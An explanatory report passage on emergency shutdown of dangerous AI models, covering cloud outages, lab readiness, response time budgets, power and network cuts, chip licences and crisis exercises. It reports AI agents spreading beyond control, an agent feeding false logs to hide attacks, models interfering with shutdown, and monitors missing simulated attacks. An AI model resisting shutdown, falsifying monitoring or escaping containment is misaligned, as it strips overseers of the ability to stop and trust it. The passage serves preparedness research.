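| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The region us-central-1 recovers fully |

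Recovery was slowest in the larger regions because the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database at once. Google's notice was late because its status page had also failed. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the company's services were disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes.

The fault spread much faster than the switch, and Google decided to roll out data of this kind gradually so that engineers can catch errors early. Gradual rollout suits ordinary changes, but an emergency stop has to reach every server quickly and would need a separate route. Google also wanted Service Control to "fail open", meaning that requests still go through when a check breaks. An operator of a dangerous model would want the opposite, with a server stopping if it can't confirm that it is allowed to run the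 model. This rule would turn some ordinary faults into outages, so a lab might apply it only to its most capable models.

### What labs have shown publicly

| Requirement | Evidence that labs need it | What labs have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inventory | OpenAI found a running checkpoint six days after reporting the model family shut down | No known published test of an inventory |
| A stop the model can't alter | OpenAI's engineers lost the control plane in 2024; its agents read credentials for monitoring sensors in 2026 | OpenAI promised emergency access; Anthropic has a classifier that blocks some actions before they happen |
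| Authority at any hour | OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June | OpenAI pages someone who can end an experiment, but was still writing detailed rules in August |
| Agreements with cloud hosts | Fable 5 ran on three outside clouds | All three removed it in June, but their finishing times are not public |
| Fallback services | GitLab's users got errors when Fable 5 disappeared | Anthropic kept its older models running; no lab has shown a fallback for losing all its models |
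| Rehearsal | Both outages got past testing | No known published result of a full shutdown drill |

The inventory has to cover what the agents can access as well as the copies of the model. OpenAI did not know that its agents held Hugging Face credentials until responders found the credentials in the agents' files. A complete inventory is impossible if the developer has published the weights.

Staff also need to know what justifies a stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents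 in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The levels are meant for monitoring the general risk and could mislead an engineer on duty. OpenAI's July attack began in a controlled evaluation, so for a time it would have looked like level 1.

A host that wants to help may still lose time working out what to do. *AI Kill Switches*, a 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at a Georgetown University research center, lists what anyone ordering a shutdown must find out: where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A contract could settle some of this in advance by naming a contact who answers at night and specifying the proof that the host must send. It isn't public whether Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft have such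 terms.

A fallback is useful only if it keeps working when the original service stops. In June 2026, customers could switch to Opus 4.8 because only two models were off. If Anthropic had stopped all inference, a hospital would have needed another company's model, preferably on a different cloud, or staff who could manage without one. Such preparation costs money every year. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If they do, users would need their fallbacks more than once.

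Both outages also show why a rehearsal should use the full system. OpenAI had tried its measuring tool on a test cluster without trouble, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size. Google had released its faulty code region by region, but the code never ran during the release because only a policy change could trigger it. A shutdown command that nobody has used on the real servers could have similar flaws.

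After its outage, OpenAI promised regular exercises in which staff practise restoring service by quickly replacing a whole cluster. A lab could practise emergency shutdowns on the models it already retires several times a year. When a model reaches its end date, staff could run the emergency procedure on it, time each step, and count the copies that still respond. Customers would already have moved to another model, so a mistake would do little harm.

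### A hypothetical time budget

This example uses invented numbers to show how quickly delays add up. An agent starts with access to one server, and the number it can reach doubles every 30 minutes, so after *t* minutes it can reach 2^(*t*/30) servers. After three hours, it also opens an account at an outside cloud company, which the lab's own stop doesn't cover. The agent keeps spreading until the stop has reached every server.

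| Stage | Automatic stop | Prepared staff | Unprepared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Paging | None | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Decision | None | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Spread of the stop | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Servers the agent can reach | 2 | 8 | 256 |
| Outside account? | No | No | Yes |

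The prepared staff's times for detection and decision match the 30-minute limits OpenAI set after July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They take 20 minutes to spread the stop, slightly longer than Google needed once its switch was ready. Even the unprepared staff are faster than OpenAI was on 19 July, when responders began five and a half hours after the alert.

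Saving half an hour at any stage halves the number of servers to clean up. Calling a second person when the first doesn't answer a page may be a cheaper way to save that time than building a faster monitor.

Preparation helps much less if the control plane fails. Suppose the prepared staff decide after 70 minutes, as before, but then need the 262 minutes that OpenAI's engineers took to recover every cluster in 2024. The agent would have 332 minutes and could reach about 2,100 servers. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a fault that disrupts the lab's network may also slow the agent.

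Real agents also gain access in jumps, as OpenAI's did in July, and a single administrator account could matter more than several doublings. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work at all if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

The table assumes that somebody detects it. Axios reported on a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The evaluator METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which have since been patched. The figures come from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the company has since added new monitors. But a faster response doesn't help against an attack that the monitors never catch.

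### Cutting the network or the power

When software commands fail, people can still intervene at the data center. Colgan and colleagues, whose October study found that US officials could not lawfully cut power fast enough, list the options in order of escalation. The first is monitoring, followed by voluntary disconnection and revoked credentials, then a shutdown of the model by its developer, and then a shutdown of the facility by its operator. In the last two steps, the authorities force network companies to disconnect the site, or cut its power from the grid.

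They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a data centre that rents space to many companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account and extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't detect the attacks. The developer can't intervene because its licence gives it no control over the fine-tuned agent or the hardware.

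| Physical stop | What else it disables | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| The operator switches off particular servers | Other work on those servers | Routine, if the operator is willing and knows which servers to choose |
| Network companies disconnect the site | Every other customer there, and remote repair | Technically familiar, but the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| The utility cuts grid power | The whole site once backup power runs out, and perhaps its neighbours | Technically familiar, but with no fast legal route |
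| Chips stop without renewed permission | Everything running on those chips | A proposal; versions of the technology exist but need hardening |

A disconnected model keeps running but can no longer reach anyone outside. To isolate a data center, officials would have to contact many private companies, and the model could keep using any connection they missed. The operator would also lose its usual way of managing the servers remotely and might have to send people in.

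Cutting grid power may have no immediate effect, because data centers have backup supplies. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running after losing their grid connection. An operator willing to turn off the backup supply could turn off the servers instead, so a grid cut is mainly useful when the operator refuses or can't be reached. Officials may also have many sites to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could host a rogue agent are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

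Deliberately cutting power to a shared building could interrupt service for companies with no connection to the agent. An accidental outage in July 2026 gives some idea of the effect. According to Google Cloud (2026), a cooling failure in one zone of its europe-west4 region interrupted three services for 14 hours and 55 minutes. Customers lost the use of virtual machines, storage and rented physical servers.

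### Chips that need permission to run

Some developers put expiring licenses on their models, and AI chips could have them too. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating license". The issuer could stop a group of chips by not renewing their licenses. An agent that moved its weights to another data center could not run there if those chips had also lost their licenses.

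The issuer of the chips' licences would have to know which chips the agent was using, or stop a great many at once. As with a model's licence, a longer term would delay the shutdown, while a shorter one would make every data center depend on a constant connection to the issuer. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could approve forbidden chips, and an attacker could shut down lawful ones by blocking renewals.

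The think tank accepts that today's versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, Axios reported. Countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would also need to coordinate so that all of those chips had the mechanism. Chips sold without it would keep working, so even if production began now, the licences would take years to cover most of the world's AI hardware.

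### What officials wanted in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour crisis exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that the attacker was unknown. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

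In the first half, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further aggression, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Doing both would be difficult, so uncertainty about the attacker could greatly lengthen the decision stage of a real shutdown. They found some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

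All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and get help at short notice from the companies that made and ran them, some of which would be abroad. Participants also asked for backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised telephone and internet services, so the people coordinating the response would need another way to communicate.

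These exercises are good evidence of what a crisis team would ask for, but they can't show whether any of it would work. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and most of the rest were analysts. The scenario also began after the agents had escaped, so nobody could test whether a developer could stop them early.

### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the government's ability to function. He found none of them reliable.

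The first was to explode nuclear weapons in space, sending out electromagnetic pulses that might destroy electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people would need it to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

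Shutting down the internet would be hard because it has few central points. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- Large network companies could withdraw the routes that direct traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- Officials could shut down the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States, so this may be the most practical method. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
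- Workers could physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, counting planned ones. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could find other routes.

Any of these would hurt hospitals, banks and emergency services. At best they would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from infected machines without using the internet to coordinate.

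The third option was to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needed or to find and delete it. Vermeer thought this more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A program independent enough to find and delete the rogue AI might itself escape control.

If officials can identify specific targets, Vermeer thinks cutting power to a group of data centers or a region is better than using a nuclear pulse. He concludes that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

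### Would ordinary methods work on a system that resists?

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped capable agents by ordinary methods, such as revoking credentials and ending runs. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an earlier intervention. A small number of staff using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. A more capable model would still need chips, electricity and a network, so one view is that labs mainly need to do what they already do, but faster and more completely.

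The main objection to ordinary procedures is that they are designed for accidents. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier steps on their ladder might fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but that is "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". A capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and falsifying what their monitors show.

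Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* found that some OpenAI models sometimes interfered with shutdown mechanisms even when told to allow a shutdown. Fortune also noted research by Anthropic and others showing that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, which weakens monitors that rely on that reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their motives.

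July's events don't settle the disagreement. Ordinary shutdown methods worked on persistent agents, but OpenAI does not report that those agents tried to prevent their own shutdown.

The location of a system's copies probably matters more than how strongly the system resists shutdown. If they are all on servers the lab controls, and the system can't reach those controls, the lab can stop it even if it would prefer to continue. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. This is a strong reason to pause a contained system on weak evidence, since a lab that waits for proof may have to ask other companies and governments to find the copies.
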